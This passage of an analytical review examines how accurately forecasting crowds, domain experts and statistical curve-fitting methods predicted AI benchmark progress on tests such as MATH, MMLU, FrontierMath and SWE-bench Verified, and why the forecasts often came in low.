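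The forecasters were also different people. Hypermind's two rounds are more comparable, and between them the error fell from 1.9 to 0.2 on MATH but rose from 0.4 to 0.9 on MMLU. The LEAP experts' late-2025 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro already has the largest error in the table since MATH in 2022.

### Longer horizons

Two crowds forecast MATH and MMLU several years ahead, so their errors at different horizons can be compared without changing the forecasters. The errors below are in log-odds.

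| Forecast | June 2022 | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind on MATH, August 2021 | +1.9 | +2.2 | At least +2.0 | +3.9 |
| Hypermind on MMLU, August 2021 | +0.4 | +1.3 | – | – |
| Metaculus on MATH, July 2022 | – | −0.2 | Unclear | +2.0 |
| Metaculus on MMLU, July 2022 | – | +0.3 | At least +0.2 | 0.0 |

The errors grew with the forecast horizon in every case except Metaculus' MMLU question. Some of this growth doesn't show up in percentage points. Hypermind's MATH forecast was 49 points too low for 2023 but only 46 points too low for 2025, because the score was by then close to its maximum.

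The errors for successive years are linked, however, because a record score cannot fall. Once Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH in June 2022, Hypermind's forecasts of 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024 were bound to be too low. Part of the growth in the errors therefore comes from one early surprise that also affected the later years.

Short-range forecasts can also have large errors. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points from 72% within a few months, but it rose only 2.5 points, according to AI Futures Project.

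### Low starting scores

Forecasters did worst on tests where the record score was still low. Six forecasts in the table started from a record below 50% (MATH in 2022, LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam), and their average error was about +0.7. Five started from around 50% or more (both MMLU forecasts, MATH in 2023 and the two for SWE-bench Verified), and their average error was +0.1.

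Humanity's Last Exam is the exception among the benchmarks with low starting scores, because the Metaculus crowd overestimated progress on it. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% when the test came out. A low starting score seems to make large errors more likely, in either direction.

The limited range of possible scores explains part of the pattern. In 2021 the MATH record was 6.9% and the crowd forecast 12.7%. Since the record could not fall, the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be up to 87.3 points too low. On new and difficult tests, the average error (result minus forecast) will therefore tend to be positive even if forecasters choose good medians. A fairer check for bias is to count how often results exceed the median, which should happen about half the time if the forecasts are unbiased.

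### Comparing the forecasters

Few comparisons between groups hold both the question and the date fixed, and in most of them something else differed too.

| Groups compared | Same question and date? | Who was closer | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and domain experts, 2022 tournament | Yes | Experts, on all four AI questions | Some experts had probably heard of Minerva earlier |
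| Metaculus and Hypermind, forecasts for June 2023 | Same questions, but Hypermind closed four weeks later | Metaculus on MMLU, about equal on MATH | Hypermind's participants could read Steinhardt's reasoning |
| AI Digest respondents before and after o3 | Same question, a few weeks apart | Later respondents on FrontierMath | Later respondents knew o3's score |
| AI Digest respondents with short and long timelines | Same questions, similar dates | No clear difference | Little that is known |
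| LEAP experts and superforecasters, spring 2026 | Yes | Too early to say | Knowledge of the field |

The date of a forecast can matter more than who makes it. The median FrontierMath forecasts from before and after o3 differed by 2.1 in log-odds, while the Metaculus and Hypermind forecasts for MMLU differed by 0.6. Metaculus's closing median for the best MATH score by 2025 was almost exact, but o1 had set the record more than three months earlier.

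Hypermind's MMLU forecast is better evidence of a difference in skill or effort, because its later closing date should have helped. The tournament results also suggest that experts had an advantage over superforecasters in 2022, although the experts' greater optimism about technology in general may explain part of that advantage.

That gap seems to have narrowed. In LEAP's fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, and that experts usually expected more progress when the groups disagreed. But in the eighth survey, the institute reported that the superforecasters' median date for a majority of the panel agreeing that artificial general intelligence exists was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100. The view that superforecasters are the more sceptical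 group probably rests on the 2022 results.

AI enthusiasts did well in the 2025 survey, though not on every test. Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project came 10th and 16th out of 413, and both made their forecasts after o3 was announced. The project's staff did particularly well on Cybench, where most people's forecasts were too low. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, while Larsen and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, and in each case their forecasts were too high. General optimism about AI would produce the same pattern without special insight into the tests. Optimism can't explain all of their success, though, because they also did well on a question about public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and Epoch AI puts the result at about 0.6%.

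*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking how well calibrated each type of forecaster is on questions that resolve within six to 24 months. This would help a lot, but the review misreads the existing record. It reports that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. No panel of researchers made forecasts in the first year, so there is no earlier result to compare theirs with. The first year's forecasters were Hypermind's open crowd, while the second year's superforecasters came mostly from the tournament.

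### Would machine learning researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine learning researcher would have been further off than the 2021 crowd, but this remains untested. In the large surveys, researchers estimate when AI will reach milestones such as writing a bestselling novel. They aren't asked for scores on MATH or MMLU. The surveys provide little evidence that researchers generally underestimate AI progress.

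Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 and compared their answers with those from a similar 2016 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The 2016 forecasts implied that AI would reach about four of the milestones by the start of 2022, and it reached two. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and AI reached one. Both groups expected slightly too much progress, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

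Levermore (2023) checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey as of February 2023. He judged that AI had reached 10 of them, and the researchers surveyed had expected about 9. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to happen 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

The researchers' forecasts were good overall, but AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The median respondent gave an even chance of AI writing good Python code by 2026, but Levermore thought it could already do so by early 2023. The median respondent also gave an even chance of a robot folding laundry as well as a person within five and a half years, which had not happened. The researchers seem to have tended to underestimate language models, as the Hypermind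 crowd did, but these results don't show that they forecast worse than the crowd.

Some of these judgements are debatable. Levermore counts beating professionals at all Atari games as not yet done, while Zhang and colleagues accept that a DeepMind system beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. His tally also ends a month before GPT-4 came out, so it leaves out the period in which AI advanced most.

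Researchers have since brought some of their forecasts forward. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. Together, the respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Such a large change in one year suggests that recent progress had surprised them, but it doesn't show how accurately they would have forecast benchmark results.

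Some later writing nevertheless presents the guess as fact. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that forecasters underpredicted progress and that "experts underpredicted progress even more". It cites Steinhardt's 2023 review, but he reported there that experts who made formal forecasts had done better than generalists.

### Correlated results and neglected overpredictions

The 14 forecasts in the first table are far fewer than 14 independent tests. GPT-4 set both of the 2023 records. Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest survey's benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they partly measure the same general ability. If four forecast errors each have a correlation of 0.5 with the others, their average is as uncertain as the average of 1.6 independent errors (4/(1 + 3 × 0.5)). Nobody has measured the correlation, but it can't be perfect, because GPT-5.2 beat the LEAP experts' forecast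 on LiveCodeBench Pro while GPT-5.2 Pro fell short of the Metaculus crowd's forecast on Humanity's Last Exam.

The choice of tests also affects the forecasting record. Organisers prefer benchmarks that current models fail, since a forecast for a nearly saturated test would be of little interest. Scores can rise furthest on the benchmarks that models fail, so a cautious forecast can be most wrong there.

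People then pay more attention to the surprises. When Steinhardt reviewed the forecasts again in 2023, he covered only MATH and MMLU. He left out the two vision benchmarks, where the 2021 crowd had forecast best and made its only overprediction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites MATH, MMLU and o3's jump on FrontierMath as evidence that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". But the people who forecast FrontierMath after that jump overestimated further progress.

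The forecasts for QuALITY, Humanity's Last Exam and *AI 2027*'s SWE-bench Verified score, three of the less familiar ones in the table, were all too high. Without them, 9 of 11 results exceeded the forecast. If results were independent and equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, at least 9 of 11 would exceed it only about 3% of the time. Including the three makes the count 9 of 14, and under the same assumptions at least that many would exceed the forecast about 21% of the time. It also lowers the median error from +0.4 to +0.2. Because the results are correlated, both counts are weaker evidence of bias than these percentages suggest.

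People can also explain overpredictions more forgivingly than underpredictions. Epoch AI suggested that the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified might be chance and that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of it. This is sensible, but the OSWorld forecast was too low by almost the same amount in log-odds, so that miss calls for the same caution. The overprediction in *AI 2027* was larger and is harder to dismiss. AI Futures Project estimated that the scenario's quantitative measures advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%.

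The misses look less dramatic across a broader set of questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 about quantities or dates, and finds that the crowd clearly beat naive baselines. An earlier analysis, which used only a small subset of the questions, had found that the crowd's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.237, barely better than always answering 50%.

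## Why the forecasts came in low, and whether extrapolation does better

Nobody has run an experiment to find out why forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, so the evidence for each proposed cause is indirect. The worst miss, on MATH in 2022, most likely happened because the previous best score was a poor guide to what models could soon do, and several new methods then arrived together. Fitting a curve to past scores would not have prevented that miss, because there were no scores well above zero to fit. On the three tests from 2025 that allow a direct comparison, a statistical forecast was slightly closer than the median person's forecast on two and much worse on the third.

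### Few scores, and old ones

In 2021 the published results on MATH came from seven versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues reported scores between 3.0% and 6.9%, and model size hardly seemed to affect them. Nobody could tell from these results how fast scores would rise.

The MATH record was also easy to beat. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva, it raised the record by 43 points on MATH but by only four on GSM8K, from 74.4% to 78.5%. PaLM had set the old GSM8K record with 540 billion parameters and majority voting, while the old MATH record came from a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and no one had published a MATH score for a much better system.

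Scarce data can't explain the errors on MMLU, though. By July 2022 the MMLU leaderboard had scores from 32.4% for GPT-2 to 67.5% for Chinchilla, yet Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was almost 14 points too low. Having little data also justifies only a wider range around a forecast, not a lower forecast.

### Straight lines and S-curves

The 2021 crowd expected progress on MATH to speed up. Its median forecasts were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%. In log-odds these are −1.93, −1.32, −0.80 and 0.08, which is close to a straight line, so the forecasts roughly follow the lower half of an S-curve. They don't fit the popular explanation that test scores often follow an S-curve and people forecast too low because they expect the same number of points every year, even when the steep part begins.

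It underestimated the speed of progress instead. Its first forecast implied that log-odds would rise by about 0.5 a year from the March 2021 record of 6.9%, but they rose by about 2.0 a year.

Assuming that progress follows an S-curve can also produce forecasts that are too high, as it did for SWE-bench Verified in the AI Digest survey. On Cybench, respondents whose forecasts were too low often hadn't extrapolated any trend.

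### Methods that combine

Minerva's results show how combining methods can surprise people who consider each method separately. The table shows Minerva's MATH scores converted to log-odds.

| Parameters | Gain from mathematical training | Further gain from majority vote | The same vote, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.4 | 0.73 | 11 |
| 62 billion | 2.1 | 0.70 | 16 |
| 540 billion | 1.7 | 0.69 | 17 |

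Voting raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.7 at every model size. If it had the same effect on the largest PaLM without mathematical training, it would have raised the score from 8.8% to about 16%, a gain of 7 points. After the training, it added 17 points. A forecaster who worked out how many points training and voting would each add to PaLM separately, and then summed them, would have predicted about 41% for the two together. The actual score was 50.3%.

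Hendrycks and colleagues had found a hint that specialised data would help. A GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters and extra mathematical training scored 5.4%, close to the 5.6% of a GPT-3 130 times its size without that training. But both scores were so low that few readers would have seen a breakthrough in them. The same paper reported that models did worse when they wrote out the steps, which was a reason to expect little from better prompting.

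Reinforcement learning later raised MATH scores close to the maximum. It probably explains why the 2022 Metaculus forecast of 88% for June 2025 was too low, although many other things could have changed over those three years.

Overlooked methods explain less of the error in the 2025 survey. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning models before the survey opened, so respondents could take them into account. They still underestimated scores on Cybench and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast also fits this explanation poorly, because he overlooked one important source of gains on MATH, larger amounts of general training text, but was only 3.4 points off.

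Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. In the 2022 tournament, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, as Planned Obsolescence pointed out in 2023. Anyone who expects small budgets will probably expect weaker models. But underestimated spending can't fully explain the low forecasts either, since Chinchilla set the 2022 record on MMLU with the same computing power as the model it replaced.

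### Starting figures, old forecasts and narrow ranges

Hypermind displayed the current score, and AI Digest listed the record for each test. People may start from such a figure and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The best evidence for this is Cybench, where AI Digest listed a record of 35% although another organisation had already measured 45%.

A question about AI companies' revenue in the same survey gives a rough idea of how much an outdated starting figure matters. The organisers listed $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within the year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which would still have left more than three-quarters of the error.

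Anchoring also doesn't explain the SWE-bench Verified forecasts, because the median was too high even though the listed record was out of date for several weeks. To measure anchoring, an organiser would have to show different starting scores to randomly chosen groups, and none of these contests did that.

The age of the forecasts explains the error on MMLU better than the error on MATH. The 2021 crowd's forecasts were nine months old when they resolved. On MMLU, Gopher had passed the crowd's median by December 2021, so a forecaster who revised in January would have removed part of the error. On MATH, the published record stayed at 6.9% until the last day, so a forecaster revising in May 2022 would have had little new evidence. The tournament's superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts a great deal when they revised them, but were still too low.

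Narrow ranges made the 2021 result look worse. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The ranges were narrow partly because Hypermind limited the width of distributions, but a wider range does not raise a low median. The AI Digest respondents' 80% ranges contained the results about as often as they should, but their median for Cybench was still 20 points too low.

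### Private results and popular targets

Laboratories know their own scores before anyone else. When the participant who had seen GPT-4's MMLU score before it was published explained why they had skipped the question, one reader replied that insiders should take part because the aim is accuracy. Another answered that insiders who did so would be breaking a promise to the company that had trusted them. As long as insiders stay out, forecasts will tend to be low, because they are based on public scores, which tend to lag behind the best private ones.

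The lag is usually months long, so it should matter most for short-range forecasts. It can't explain the error in the MATH forecast for 2022, because neither PaLM nor Minerva existed when entries closed in September 2021.

Companies also work directly on the tests that people forecast. Epoch AI notes that some of their employees have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this kind of pressure and the leaking of test questions into training data among the reasons benchmarks lose their value. It adds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

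The 2025 survey suggests that forecasters considered this effort but misjudged companies' incentives in both directions, though the evidence comes from only two tests. Respondents knew that companies were working on SWE-bench Verified and forecast too high a score. On Cybench, many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, and their forecast was too low. If forecasters had ignored the effort, their forecasts should instead have been lowest, relative to the results, on the most popular targets.

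### Fitting a logistic curve

The statistical alternative is to choose a curve, fit it to past scores and extend it. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where p is the score and x is the date, or the logarithm of a model's size or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). The number b sets how steep the curve is, and a moves it left or right. In log-odds the curve becomes a straight line:

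ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bx.

The procedure converts the scores to log-odds, fits a straight line and converts the result back to a score. Here are the four GPT-2 results on MATH from 2021.

| Parameters | Logarithm of parameters (base 10) | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 8.00 | 5.4% | −2.86 |
| 0.3 billion | 8.48 | 6.2% | −2.72 |
| 0.7 billion | 8.85 | 6.4% | −2.68 |
| 1.5 billion | 9.18 | 6.9% | −2.60 |

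The best-fitting line passes through the averages, which are 8.62 for the base-10 logarithm of parameter count and −2.72 for the log-odds of the score. It rises by 0.212 for every tenfold increase in parameters. A score of 40% has log-odds of −0.41, which is 2.31 above the average. Dividing 2.31 by 0.212 gives 10.9 tenfold increases from the average size, so a model would need about 10^19.5 parameters to score 40%.

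Hendrycks and colleagues assumed a straight line in percentage points and calculated 10^35 parameters. Fitting a straight line to these four scores gives a similar figure. A third option is a logistic curve that starts from 5% instead of zero, which assumes that even a very weak model gets a few answers right by luck.

| Curve fitted to the same four scores | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|
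| Straight line in percentage points | About 10^36 |
| Logistic from 0% to 100% | About 3 × 10^19 |
| Logistic from 5% to 100% | About 5 × 10^11 |

All three curves fit every score to within about a third of a point, roughly the sampling error on a test of 5,000 problems, so the data can't distinguish between them. Yet their estimates of the parameters needed to reach 40% differ by more than 24 orders of magnitude. Minerva passed 40% with 6 × 10^10 parameters, so the third curve came closest, but mostly by luck. One version of GPT-3 scored 3.0%, which rules out the curve's floor of 5%, and PaLM scored only 8.8% at about the size where the curve reaches 40%.

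Forecasting over time was even harder, because in 2021 there was only one record score to start from. One score can't determine both a and b, so any slope would fit it.

| Assumed rise in log-odds per year | MATH score in June 2022, starting from 6.9% in March 2021 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 80% |

The first row shows the crowd's forecast and the third shows what happened. Both are equally consistent with the 6.9% score, so forecasters have to estimate the slope from other evidence, such as the history of other tests.

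A second score near the floor would have helped only a little, because small errors in low scores cause large errors in the slope. An error of one percentage point changes the log-odds by 0.16 when the score is 6.9%, but by only 0.04 when it is 50%.

Even in hindsight, several curves can fit a benchmark's scores about equally well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits three shapes to just seven record scores on MMLU from between 2020 and 2025: a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (an S-curve whose two ends bend at different rates) and a straight line. The logistic curve fits best, with a ceiling of 94%. But on a standard measure that penalises complicated curves, where lower is better, the three score 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0, and these differences are too small to reject any of them. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve levels off at an impossible 104%.

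### Tests on held-out models

A curve that fits old scores may still predict new ones badly. Researchers check this by fitting the curve without the newest or strongest models, then comparing its predictions with those models' actual scores.

David Owen extrapolated benchmark scores from training compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Companies often train a small model on extra text because it is cheaper to run than a larger one, so Owen adjusted each model's compute to the least that should give a model of the same quality. He fitted S-curves and extended them to models with about ten times more compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. A task forecast at 50% could therefore often have come in near 30%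 or 70%.

Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, which makes it harder to predict scores from compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by predicting scores from other scores. They collected results on common benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. A single combined measure, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three measures explained about 97%. They then fitted a logistic curve to predict the target score from these three measures.

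Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They chose tasks on which scores seem to jump as models grow, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Their method predicted the jumps much better than training compute did, even when most of the models used for fitting were barely above chance. Using data from weaker models, the method also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of multi-step tasks.

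"Observational Scaling Laws" published its fitted equations in May 2024, before the next models came out, which is rare in this field. By September, 20 new models had been collected to test the equations, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit them. The predictions matched the new results well.

This is good evidence that benchmark scores move together. But the method needs a model's scores on other tests, so the model must already exist. Unlike the Hypermind and Metaculus forecasts, the method can't be used to predict how good the best model will be next June.

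Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to add the missing date. They compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, always fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. Two methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a score with a logistic curve. That measure was either the combined benchmark measure that Ruan and colleagues had used or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

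| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error from compute, in points | Typical error from release date, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark measure | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The errors are root mean squares, which give extra weight to large misses, and they cover only models that were the best of their time. Release date worked better than compute in both two-step methods. It is also easier to find, since companies rarely publish how much compute they use. But there were few of these leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the table is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

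In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast results on three of the tests in the AI Digest survey. Their forecasts were for January 2026, and the survey's were for the end of December 2025.

| Test | Statistical forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

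On the first two tests, the statistical forecast was a little closer than the survey and erred in the same direction. On RE-Bench it was far too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1, which matches the experts' reference solutions, around December 2026, but the best model passed it a year earlier. Their 95% range, August 2025 to May 2033, included the result, but a range of nearly eight years is too wide for most people to plan around.

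The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The statistical forecast came out a few weeks after the survey closed, and about a third of the survey's respondents had answered before o3. The RE-Bench forecast relied on eight models that METR had tested without much effort to get their best performance, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this could make the forecast too low. They also warned that reasoning models might bring faster progress than they predicted, since nearly all their data came from before those models, but progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than they predicted.

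Statistical prediction works better over shorter distances. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends curves from earlier saved versions of a model to a later one in the same training run, and closely predicts the later version's performance. A developer can use this method to decide whether to continue an expensive training run, but it is little help in predicting what a different company will release next year.

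### Would a trend have caught the jumps?

Extrapolation would not have done better for MATH in June 2022. The 2021 data had only one record, 6.9%, so a trend line through it could have given almost any forecast, and nothing in the data favoured 50%.

Extrapolation might have done better than the crowd on MMLU. The leaderboard lists GPT-2 (February 2019) at 32.4% and GPT-3 (July 2020) at 43.9%. A logistic curve through these two points reaches about 60% in June 2022, or about 70% if the curve's lower limit is 25%, the score expected from guessing. The crowd had forecast 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. This calculation was made with hindsight, and researchers may not have tested the two models in the same way, but it shows that the information for a better forecast was available.

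The same method gives mixed results for the following year. On MMLU, a curve from GPT-3's 43.9% to Chinchilla's 67.5%, again starting from 25%, predicts 84% for June 2023, much closer to the result of 86.4% than Hypermind's forecast of 72.5%. On MATH, a curve through the records of 6.9% and 50.3% predicts 88%, 18 points above the result of 69.6%, because it treats a one-time jump as a lasting rate of progress. Steinhardt avoided this error in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* by reducing his trend by 40%, a judgement that improved the forecast.

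The December 2024 jump on FrontierMath was much like the one on MATH. The benchmark was about a month old and the record was 2%, so there was no trend to extend before o3 scored about 25%. After that, extrapolation contributed to a forecast that was too high. An Epoch AI writer argued that 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, partly because of simulations based on the few scores then available, but the result was 40.7%.

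### Indices that merge many tests

Merging benchmarks should make progress easier to predict, because the peculiarities of individual tests partly cancel out. A merged index can also keep rising after its older tests reach their ceilings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

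score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values that best match 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation makes no use of dates, yet the capability of the best models turns out to rise in a nearly straight line over time.

Ho and colleagues found that the merged measure also predicts METR's time horizons better than most single tests do. It explained 85% of the variation in time horizons among models it had not been fitted to, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Together with Owen's errors of 6 and 18 points, this is fairly strong evidence that general progress is easier to predict than the score on one test.

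Progress on a merged index can still speed up or slow down. Ho and colleagues deliberately tested extrapolation at the hardest moment, extending the trend from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year. An automated search for a change in the trend's slope found one in April 2024, with progress about 1.95 times as fast afterwards. However, in artificial data with no change in slope, the same search falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

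Later work by Epoch AI supports this. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index grew 90% faster from April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curves by how well they predict scores left out of the fit. Two separate straight lines did best on three of four measures. This fit describes the past well, but it doesn't show when the slope will next change, which a forecaster needs to know.

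Reasoning models account for much of the recent rapid progress. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use reasoning. A forecaster who extrapolated only from models without reasoning would have underestimated the index by a further 8 points each year.

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the size of a step on such an index depends on the assumptions behind it, so a straight line could become a curve under a different but equally sensible scale. It adds that developers and testers choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so the speed-up in both the index and the time horizons might come from a shared flaw in measurement. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it seems. The objection about scale matters less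 if the goal is only to forecast the index itself, because its publisher sets the scale.

Predicting the score on a single test from the index is also hard. A forecaster needs the test's difficulty and slope as well as the models' future capability, and for a new test the difficulty and slope are the least certain. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them are close to zero. A forecast based on those estimates would be too low, and people's forecasts have also missed by the most on this kind of test.
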